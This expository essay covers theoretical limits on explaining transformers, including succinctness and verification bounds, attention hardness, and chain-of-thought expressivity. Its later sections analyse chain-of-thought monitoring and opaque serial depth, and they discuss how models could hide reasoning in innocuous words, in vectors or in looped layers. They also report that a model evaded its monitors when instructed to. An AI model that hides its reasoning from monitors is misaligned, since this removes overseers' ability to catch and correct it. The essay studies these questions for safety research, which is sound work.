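Few other results fit the form of an explanation bound so well. This one specifies the class of models, the explanation language and the measure of size, allows no error, and doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It also distinguishes transformers from recurrent networks, their main rivals. Translating a recurrent network into an automaton produces one at most exponentially large in the size of the network's state, whereas translating a transformer can produce a doubly exponential increase.

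But the bound depends on requiring exact agreement over texts of every length. When the column numbers have five bits, the transformer accepts only one text, which has about 962 billion symbols. The explanation "it always answers no" is therefore good enough if we allow a single error, or if we consider only texts of up to 900 billion symbols, which is far more than anyone would give to a real model.

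The choice of explanation language matters even more. A recurrent network with one bit of state can compute parity, but no temporal formula of any size can. If only temporal formulas count as explanations, every transformer of this type has one and some tiny recurrent networks have none, so the comparison favors transformers. The five steps above are also a short explanation of the counting transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues first write their version as a program in Boolean RASP, a small language whose basic operation is to look up one other position. The number of lines grows only in proportion to $n$. They then turn the program into a transformer line by line, and the result of each line becomes one entry in the model's vectors. For a transformer built this way, the program is a causal explanation, which a researcher can test by changing one of those entries.

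Real attention uses softmax and does not pick out a single position. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether fixed-precision softmax transformers are equally succinct, but one of their results gives reason to doubt it. The counting text requires heads that find the most recent match, whereas fixed-precision softmax models without position embeddings recognise the same languages as transformers whose heads look back and always take the earliest match. Deciding whether one of these earliest-match transformers accepts any text at all also appears to be an easier problem. However, deployed models have position information, which can favour recent tokens.

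No one has shown that training produces models like these. In the five-bit case, the correct answer is "no" for every text short enough to appear in a training set, so a model that always answers "no" would fit the data perfectly. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find succinct transformers.

### Checking an explanation

The same construction shows how hard it can be to check an explanation. The explanation "it always answers no" is correct exactly when the transformer accepts no text. Deciding whether a transformer accepts no text is called the emptiness problem. For these transformers it is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two transformers give the same answer on every text is also EXPSPACE-complete, so checking a surrogate that is itself a transformer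 can be just as hard. The result strengthens the NEXPTIME-hardness that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved for fixed-width transformers, and uses a simpler form of attention.

Recurrent networks are easier to check in theory. To check whether a network with 1,000 bits of state accepts any text, a program could guess the text one token at a time. It would only have to store the current state and a count of the steps. The count needs about another 1,000 bits, since a text with more than $2^{1000}$ tokens would repeat a state. Savitch proved in 1970 that a program can replace the guessing with a systematic search if the memory is squared. The emptiness problem for recurrent networks is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory, provided that each update of the state also needs only polynomial memory.

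| Formalism | Does it accept any text? |
| --- | --- |
| Finite automaton | Polynomial time |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Recurrent network with fixed precision | In PSPACE |
| Transformer whose heads look back and take the earliest match | In NEXPTIME |
| Transformer whose heads look back and take the most recent match | EXPSPACE-complete |

EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, so in the worst case verifying a transformer of this type is harder than verifying a recurrent network of the same size.

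The difference disappears if a model can read at most $T$ tokens and $T$ counts as part of the size of the problem. We can then check a proposed text by running the model, so the emptiness problem is in NP for both transformers and recurrent networks. MLP layers are enough to make it NP-hard in both. The extra difficulty of transformers comes from texts longer than any context window, as with the counter.

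Even so, Bergsträßer and colleagues note that verifying transformers remains largely out of reach, while tools for verifying feedforward networks have made substantial progress over the past decade and compete in an annual contest. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

### What a fixed amount of memory cannot hold

A different separation applies to short texts and ordinary tasks. Two groups, one led by Samy Jelassi and the other by Satwik Bhattamishra, showed in 2024 that to copy a text or look up an item in it, a recurrent network needs a state that grows with the length of the input, while a small transformer can do both.

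The argument for copying is a simple count. A network with $m$ bits of state has $2^m$ possible states. After it has read the text, the state determines everything it writes, so it can write at most $2^m$ different texts. There are $V^n$ texts of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and copying all of them requires

$$m \ge n \log_2 V .$$

For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about 15,610 bits. Unlike the bound from the binary counter, this one holds for nearly all inputs. With 15,500 bits, the network can copy at most about one in $10^{33}$ of the possible texts. But natural text is more predictable than random tokens, so a network that compresses it well needs fewer bits.

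For lookup, suppose that the text gives a yes or no for each of 1,000 names and then asks about one of them. There are $2^{1000}$ possible lists. If two of them lead to the same state, the network gives the wrong answer about some name on which they differ, so it needs 1,000 bits. In terms of communication, one person sees the list and sends a message to another, who sees only the question. The state is the message, and its sender doesn't know what the question will be. Accepting some errors lowers the requirement but does not remove it. For a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers on random lists and names, the state still needs at least

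$$n\,\big(1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits, which is 531 for 1,000 names and 10% errors. The order of the text matters too. If the question comes first, the network only has to remember one name, which takes ten bits, and wait for it to appear.

A transformer can do this task with the same key-value lookup as an induction head. Vectors with ten entries, each +1 or −1, are enough to give each of 1,000 names its own vector. A query scores 10 with its matching key and at most 8 with any other. Multiplying the scores by 7 before the softmax gives the right position more than 99.9% of the weight. Twenty entries would be enough for a million names. To copy a text, the model can repeatedly look up the last few tokens it has written and output the token that followed them in the original. This works as long as no such group of tokens occurs twice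 in the original.

The counting argument applies to any machine, so it doesn't show that transformers use less memory. A transformer meets the memory requirement by storing a key and a value for every token in every layer. In the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, this takes 12 × 2 × 768 × 16 = 294,912 bits per token, compared with the 15.6 bits needed to identify a token. A transformer's memory grows with the text while its weights stay the same, whereas a recurrent network has a state of fixed size.

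The memory bound is a more realistic limit on explanation than the one from the binary counter, because trained transformers do copy and look things up, and the number of states needed is large even for short texts. An automaton that copies ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about $10^{47}$ states. The bound also means that a researcher who trains a recurrent surrogate to imitate a transformer cannot expect it to reproduce lookups over arbitrarily long texts, whatever the training method.

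But this limit applies only to explanations that have a fixed memory. "The model repeats the text" is a complete account of the copying behaviour, and the description of the two induction heads explains what causes it. Excluding them would mean excluding any explanation that can refer back to the text, which is how people normally explain a task like this. The premise is also true of systems without attention, since an ordinary program that can reread a file has the same advantage over an automaton.

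### The time that attention takes

Computing an attention head directly means comparing every query with every key. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this gives $10^{10}$ pairs, or about half as many if each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. A recurrent network needs only 100,000 steps. If no method could compute attention much faster than comparing all the pairs, no surrogate that runs in nearly linear time, such as Mamba, could match an attention head on every text. This would be an explanation bound measured in running time.

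Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved a limit on how fast attention can be approximated in 2023, under an assumption about logic puzzles. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. For every $q > 0$, there are constants $D$, $B$ and $C$ such that no algorithm can compute attention over $n$ tokens in time proportional to $n^{2-q}$ with an error of at most $n^{-C}$ when the queries and keys each have $D \log n$ entries of size up to $B\sqrt{\log n}$.

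The size of the entries matters because attention is easy to compute when all the scores are close to zero. In that case $e^s$ is approximately $1 + s$, so the sum in the numerator of the softmax average becomes

$$\sum_j (1 + q_i \cdot k_j)\,v_j \;=\; \sum_j v_j + \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_i .$$

The two sums over $j$ are the same for every query, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. Larger scores need more terms of the series for $e^s$. Alman and Song found an algorithm that takes almost linear time when the entries grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

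Their limit did not rule out a fast algorithm with a tiny error such as $n^{-100}$, because $C$ could be very large. Haverbeck and colleagues closed this gap in September 2026, under the same assumption. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2. They proved that no algorithm substantially faster than quadratic can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs. Even if an algorithm can spend any polynomial amount of time preparing the stored keys and values in advance, the time for each new token must still grow almost in proportion to the number of stored tokens. All of these results concern the worst case, so fast approximations can still work well on typical texts.

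Even if the assumption held, the bound would have little bearing on understanding, because an explanation can be correct and clear without being faster to run than the model. The bound would rule out a shortcut for calculating what a head does on every text, but the calculation itself has three steps: computing scores, applying softmax and taking a weighted sum.

### From logic puzzles to attention

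The assumption is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $m$ variables makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause joins at most $k$ variables or negated variables with "or". Trying every assignment takes $2^m$ attempts. According to SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves every case of this problem in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)m}$.

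A fast algorithm for attention would contradict SETH through a chain of translations. Split the variables into two halves. For each assignment to one half, write a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) uses this encoding. For example, let $p$ and $q$ be one half of the variables and $r$ and $s$ the other, and take the formula

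$$(p \vee r) \wedge (\neg q \vee s) \wedge (\neg p \vee \neg s).$$

Setting $p$ and $q$ to false gives the vector (1, 0, 0), because it leaves only the first clause unsatisfied. Setting $r$ to true and $s$ to false gives (0, 1, 0). These two vectors have no 1 in the same position, so the two halves together make the formula true. If $r$ and $s$ are both false, the second vector is (1, 1, 0). Both vectors then have a 1 in the first position, so the first clause fails.

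The puzzle has now become the orthogonal-vectors problem, which is to find two vectors, one from each list, whose product is zero. With 40 variables, each list has $2^{20}$ vectors, or about a million, and comparing all pairs takes $2^{40}$ steps. An algorithm that took time $N^{1.9}$ for lists of $N$ vectors would need about $2^{38}$ steps here and $2^{0.95m}$ for $m$ variables, which is impossible for large enough $k$ if SETH holds. Alman and Song used the related problem of finding two vectors that are unusually close together. Aviad Rubinstein had proved in 2018 that this takes nearly quadratic time if SETH holds. Attention can find such pairs if the queries encode one list and the keys the other, because close vectors then get high scores.

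### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH was the assumption that puzzles with up to three variables per clause require exponential time (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false. Within a month, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

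The new algorithms even count all the solutions, for any fixed $k$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

$$2^{O(m \log\log m / \sqrt{\log m})} .$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $m$, and the running time is still far more than polynomial. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be $0.75m$ for $2^{64}$ variables and $0.5m$ for $2^{256}$.

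The theorems of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues are still valid as implications, but they rest on a false assumption, so they no longer support their conclusions. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes a similar situation for other refuted conjectures, where the chains of translations remain valid but no longer have a source of hardness.

Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out algorithms that take time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on formulas of length $L$. They show that it can replace ETH in many proofs if we accept a slightly weaker conclusion. But it cannot support a quadratic bound for attention through the chain above, because an algorithm for orthogonal vectors in time $N^{1.9}$ would lead to one for logic puzzles in time $2^{0.95m}$, which the Satisfiability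 Hypothesis allows.

### What still supports a quadratic bound

Another possible starting point is the orthogonal-vectors conjecture. It states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $c$ such that no algorithm running in time $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ can find an orthogonal pair between two lists of $N$ vectors with $c \log N$ entries each. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde used this conjecture to prove a quadratic bound for attention when the number of entries in each query and key grows faster than $\log n$. The refutation of SETH does not affect that bound, but in terms of additive error the bound rules out only extremely accurate approximations. The bounds of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues are less secure because they depend on Rubinstein's theorem about close pairs, which assumes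 SETH. They remain supported if that theorem can be proved from the orthogonal-vectors conjecture instead. Alman and Yu also assumed SETH to prove a related limit on alternatives to attention that run in well under quadratic time, and that limit remains supported only if its proof can start from the same conjecture.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (Chukhin, 2026) described the conjecture as still open in early November. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for logic puzzles, but nobody knows how to use fast algorithms for logic puzzles to find orthogonal vectors. The best known method for finding them takes time $N^{2 - 1/O(\log c)}$, and its advantage over comparing all pairs shrinks as the vectors get longer.

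The conjecture has lost its main support, however, which was that SETH implied it. Long experience is weak evidence by itself. Theorists had also believed for decades that finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero takes essentially quadratic time, and that conjecture was refuted in the same month by an algorithm that takes time $n^{1.9992}$.

Some new support does not depend on any conjecture. Chukhin proved that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates to solve the problem, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, if the number of entries per vector is a large enough power of $\log N$. Circuits with three levels of gates need on the order of $N^2$ connections even for vectors with little more than $\log_2 N$ entries. But constant-depth circuits of this kind cannot even compute a majority, so this is weak evidence about algorithms in general.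 *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives a quadratic bound from a new assumption about a special family of logic puzzles. That bound applies only to deterministic algorithms and to vectors with somewhat more than $(\log N)^2$ entries, so it doesn't directly restore the bound of Alman and Song, which concerns vectors with about $\log n$ entries.

### Why attention has not become faster

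The refutation removes a reason to believe that fast attention is impossible, but it does not provide a fast algorithm. It hasn't made logic puzzles faster to solve in practice either. Szeider calculated that the algorithm in the main part of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. A refined version in an appendix does better in theory, but it is also an exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

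Some faster algorithms for attention do exist, and they come from geometry. When the number $d$ of entries in each query and key stays fixed while the text grows, Huang and Chen can compute attention to high accuracy on all inputs in a time of about

$$n^{\,2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This is nearly linear for two or three entries and about $n^{4/3}$ for four or five. For 64 entries, a common size in language models, the exponent is about 1.94. At 100,000 tokens, that would halve the $10^{10}$ comparisons, and the logarithmic factors would probably cost more than this saves.

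## Serial depth, written reasoning and models that are no longer plain transformers

The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, but a transformer can compare every pair of tokens at the same time, so its running time need not grow as fast. A single pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out when each step needs the result of the one before. But the language models that people use in 2026 rarely answer in one pass. Most write a chain of thought, intermediate text that becomes part of their input before they answer, and some have loops or recurrent layers that a plain transformer lacks.

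### How writing adds steps

Within one pass, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. When the model writes a token, however, that token enters the next pass at the first layer. A 12-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore do about 1,200 layers of work in a row. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad someone uses to work through a hard sum.

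The five-cup task shows how written reasoning helps. After reading a list of moves, the model writes the arrangement after each move in turn. Each new token depends only on the previous arrangement, which the model has just read, and the next move, which an attention head can look up. There are 120 arrangements and 120 possible moves, so an MLP can store all 14,400 results.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that this works for every machine with a fixed number of states. The difficult part is finding the right move. A head that attends evenly to all tokens can count, but it returns the count divided by the number of tokens so far, so a count of 3 appears as 0.3 at position 10 and as 0.15 at position 20. Merrill and Sabharwal make the two comparable with a normalisation step:

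$$\varphi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\; y,\; -x,\; -y)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2y^2}} .$$

Here $x$ is the scaled count and $y$ is 1 divided by the position. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) give the same vector, and the dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the counts are equal. For counts of 3 and 4 it is 0.997. For 100 and 101 it is only about five billionths below 1, so the proof needs idealised attention that always finds the highest score. The proof also needs a slightly generalised form of normalisation.

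### What each amount of text makes possible

How much a model gains depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length $n$ of the input.

| Written tokens | What the model can do | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Problems within TC0 | TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | No known problem becomes solvable | Memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Recognise every regular language, including the five-cup task | Memory proportional to $n$, and time of about $n^2$ |
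| Polynomial in $n$ | Solve every problem in P | P |

The last row is exact, so with polynomially many written tokens these transformers solve the problems in P and no others. To prove that they can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose head moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. For each step, the model writes only the new symbol and the direction of the move, not the whole tape. Suppose the head starts in cell 0, and the machine writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* and moves right, then writes *c* and moves left. Adding up the moves puts the head in cell 1, where the machine last wrote *b*, so it reads *b* next. The transformers can't solve problems outside P because each written token takes one pass over the text so far, and a polynomial number of these passes takes polynomial time.

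*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by simulating circuits. Each written token is the output of one gate. The position embedding specifies the type of the next gate and where its inputs are, attention fetches their values, and an MLP computes the result. Simulating a circuit of $T$ gates takes about $T$ tokens, and each number in the model can have a fixed number of bits. Because the paper allows a different model for each input length, the class of problems solvable with polynomially many tokens is P/poly, the non-uniform version of P.

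They also explain why a logarithmic number of tokens helps so little. For an input of 1,024 tokens, the model might write ten. If each is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts, and a circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. This increases the circuit's size by at most a polynomial factor and its depth by only a constant. Under their assumptions about rounding, such a model therefore stays in TC0, or in AC0 if its numbers have a fixed width.

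These theorems concern what some choice of weights can do. Merrill and Sabharwal note that training may not find such weights. Their constructions also use idealised attention, although their upper limits don't depend on it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists a newer proof that models with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

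Li and colleagues also trained small models on the five-cup task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the intermediate arrangements written out, the models learned the task well. Models that received the same arrangements as training targets but could not read them back did worse, so extra training data did not explain the difference. However, Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers to track 100 moves in one pass, so writing out the steps helps most with shallow models and long inputs.

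### From a weakness to a window

If one pass is shallow, a model has to write out any long chain of dependent steps, and people can read what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to support monitoring. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require elaborate planning, and if a model must plan in writing, a monitor can examine the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs.

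Bounded depth therefore counts against a limit on explanation, because it forces part of the computation into written reasoning, the form that people find easiest to read. How much of the computation must be written out depends on how deep a single pass is. In 2026, two groups proposed ways to measure that depth.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without a readable intermediate step. They avoid counting layers, since it is unclear whether a normalisation step, for example, is a layer of its own. They imagine the network as a circuit whose gates work on ordinary floating-point numbers. A gate either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or applies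 a simple function to one number. The depth of a function $f$ is then

$$\mathrm{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The circuits must have polynomial size in the number of weights, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make every function shallow.

To apply this to a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all its passes into one circuit and mark the nodes that people can read, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of readable nodes and the next. A model that writes a million tokens has the same opaque serial depth as its longest single pass.

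In practice, nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Take an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output.

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 levels.
2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs and applies ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 levels.
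3. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 levels.

The depth is at most 9. Sums account for much of the depth in large models too, since adding $k$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 k$ levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, and wrote a program that finds somewhat looser bounds in seconds.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
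| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The bound depends only slightly on the length of the text. For the smallest model it is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for $T$ tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 levels.

For a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, the program gave only 4,096. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that such models are shallower than ordinary ones of similar size. But much of the difference comes from the number of layers rather than the experts, because the model they tested has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. They also evaluated it on shorter texts, but this makes little difference.

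### What counts as readable

Everything in this measure depends on which nodes count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a fixed standard in September 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a node as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
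- The developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- They have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other type of data.

The last condition closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to encode a model's internal vectors as long passages of English and another to turn the English back into vectors, then use both networks between passes. The system would appear to think in words, but the words would only encode the vectors.

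Ordinary later training doesn't affect the verdict, even if it makes the text illegible. This is deliberate, so that a company can work out a model's depth before training it. The drawback is that a model whose chain of thought has become gibberish can have the same score as one that writes clear English.

Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Multiplying two inputs by fixed weights, adding the results and applying ReLU takes three levels under the March definition but only one under theirs. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ entries and texts of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

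$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count gives 1,954, with 73 levels for each of the 22 layers that attend only to nearby tokens, 79 for each of the four that attend to the whole text, and 32 for choosing the output token. Both totals are less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model, so depths are comparable only under the same counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

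Across open-weight models, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. None of those that write a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Depth has increased roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will double every three to four years. Developers have instead lengthened reasoning by having models write more.

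DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an outlier on this measure because it runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, adding about 100 levels each time and 12,200 in total. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### What a shallow pass can still hide

A model can write out a reasoning step in a form that readers can't understand. In the five-cup task, it could use a different ordinary word for each of the 120 arrangements, such as "blue" for one and "river" for another. The theorems would still hold, because they require only that the tokens carry the information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that pre-training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, though heavy reinforcement learning could weaken it.

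Paraphrasing can test whether the words in a model's reasoning carry something besides their meaning. If someone replaces "blue" with "azure" and the model then loses track of the cups, the original word did. According to Sheffield and colleagues, an experiment by Anthropic found that a base model learned about as much from paraphrased reasoning as from the original. Other work found that rewording can moderately reduce performance even when no hidden information is lost, for example by removing hedging words. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, but also found that the model could evade its monitors when instructed to.

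A shallow pass can also do a lot of work in parallel, as when it combines cup moves in pairs. Developers can train a model to do in one pass what used to take several written steps, without adding depth. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra is much better than its predecessor at tasks with no chain of thought. Depth bounds don't measure this ability, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend testing it separately. They also propose tracking the total computation a system does without readable text in between. A team of agents that exchanged vectors could do far more hidden work than a single agent of similar depth.

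Some tasks seem to resist parallel shortcuts, which supports the depth argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in an environment with random outcomes, which polynomial-time algorithms can do but shallow circuits probably cannot. But this claim concerns problems that grow without limit. To conclude that a particular plan must appear in the text, we would need to know that it takes more than the few thousand levels available in one pass, and the theorems do not establish how many steps a real cyberattack requires.

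A limit on the amount of hidden serial work does not explain that work. Between two tokens, Gemma 3 1B can still perform almost 2,000 levels of computation that nobody has described. Even when a model's intermediate state is readable, it may not show the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model, which revises a whole passage in rounds. If one round produces "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", the reader learns that the answer changed but not why. Chains of thought are usually more informative, because models learned from people who wrote out their reasons.

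### Loops

A looped or recurrent-depth transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Two rounds through 60 layers have the same depth as one pass through 120. If the number of rounds is fixed, looping makes a model deeper but does not remove the limit.

This became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that less of Astra's thinking would be visible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's current frontier models have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, pointed out that reusing layers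 doesn't suppress the written reasoning and that a larger model also does more work per token.

Both replies leave room for some concern. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. At the rate depth has grown in open-weight models, even a doubling would take more than three years.

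In one variant of looping, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Normally a layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer stored for earlier tokens. In this variant, the rounds share one store, so an early round at a new token can read what the last round produced at the previous token. The hidden path then continues from token to token without passing through the text.

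### Reasoning in vectors

Other designs remove the readable step. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, so each reasoning step adds the depth of a whole pass. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its opaque depth would rise from 1,954 to about 1.9 million.

An internal vector can also hold more information than a token. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits. Its internal vector has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as much.

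The two groups disagree about a design between these extremes, in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of several tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixture as readable because training did not change and the ingredients are still ordinary tokens, which makes the depth that of one pass. Sheffield and colleagues do not count it as readable, because pre-training never gave such mixtures a meaning, so on their view the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of steps. No bound based on layers and text length applies if memory stores vectors between conversations, since the model can read, process and rewrite them indefinitely.

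### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many models in use in 2026 are no longer pure attention models. Zeng, Feng and Chen traced lookups in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models that combine softmax attention with recurrent layers. Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer related to DeltaNet. Outsiders know less about the leading closed models, whose developers do not publish their full designs.

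In a general recurrent network, each recurrent layer passes a hidden state along the text, so reasoning can continue from the first token to the last without being written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a depth on the order of $(L + T)\log D$ for $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and vectors of $D$ entries, which grows linearly with the length of the text.

Mamba and DeltaNet are much shallower because a circuit can regroup their linear updates and combine a million of them in 20 rounds. Each DeltaNet round multiplies matrices. For 128-by-128 matrices this takes about 8 levels, so 20 rounds take about 160 levels instead of a million successive updates. Sheffield and colleagues therefore class both models as moderate increases in depth, even when the software runs them one token at a time. They still find Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning, and it is the only recent open-weight model whose design has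 noticeably raised depth for a reason they consider real.

### The reach of a theorem about plain transformers

If someone derived a bound on explanation from the fixed depth of a plain transformer, it would also cover a looped model with a fixed number of rounds, which is equivalent to a deeper transformer that repeats its weights. The premise would fail if the number of rounds grew with the length of the text, because the depth would no longer be fixed. The TC0 theorem extends to hybrids with Mamba layers at logarithmic precision, but not to hybrids whose recurrent layers can carry out arbitrary rearrangements of their state, unless TC0 equals NC1. A proof that relied on softmax attention in every layer would not apply directly to either kind of hybrid.

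Even for a plain transformer, the theorem would describe only how the model produces one token. A model that writes thousands of tokens can solve problems far outside TC0 if the usual conjectures hold. A bound on a single pass also does not cover the text written between passes, which an explanation of the whole answer could use as evidence for the serial part of the work. Only the separate passes would then remain to be explained.

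Replacing the text with vectors removes this evidence without reducing what the model can compute, because a vector can encode any token the model would have written. If long hidden computation limited explanation, the limit would therefore apply to latent-reasoning models before it applied to plain transformers.
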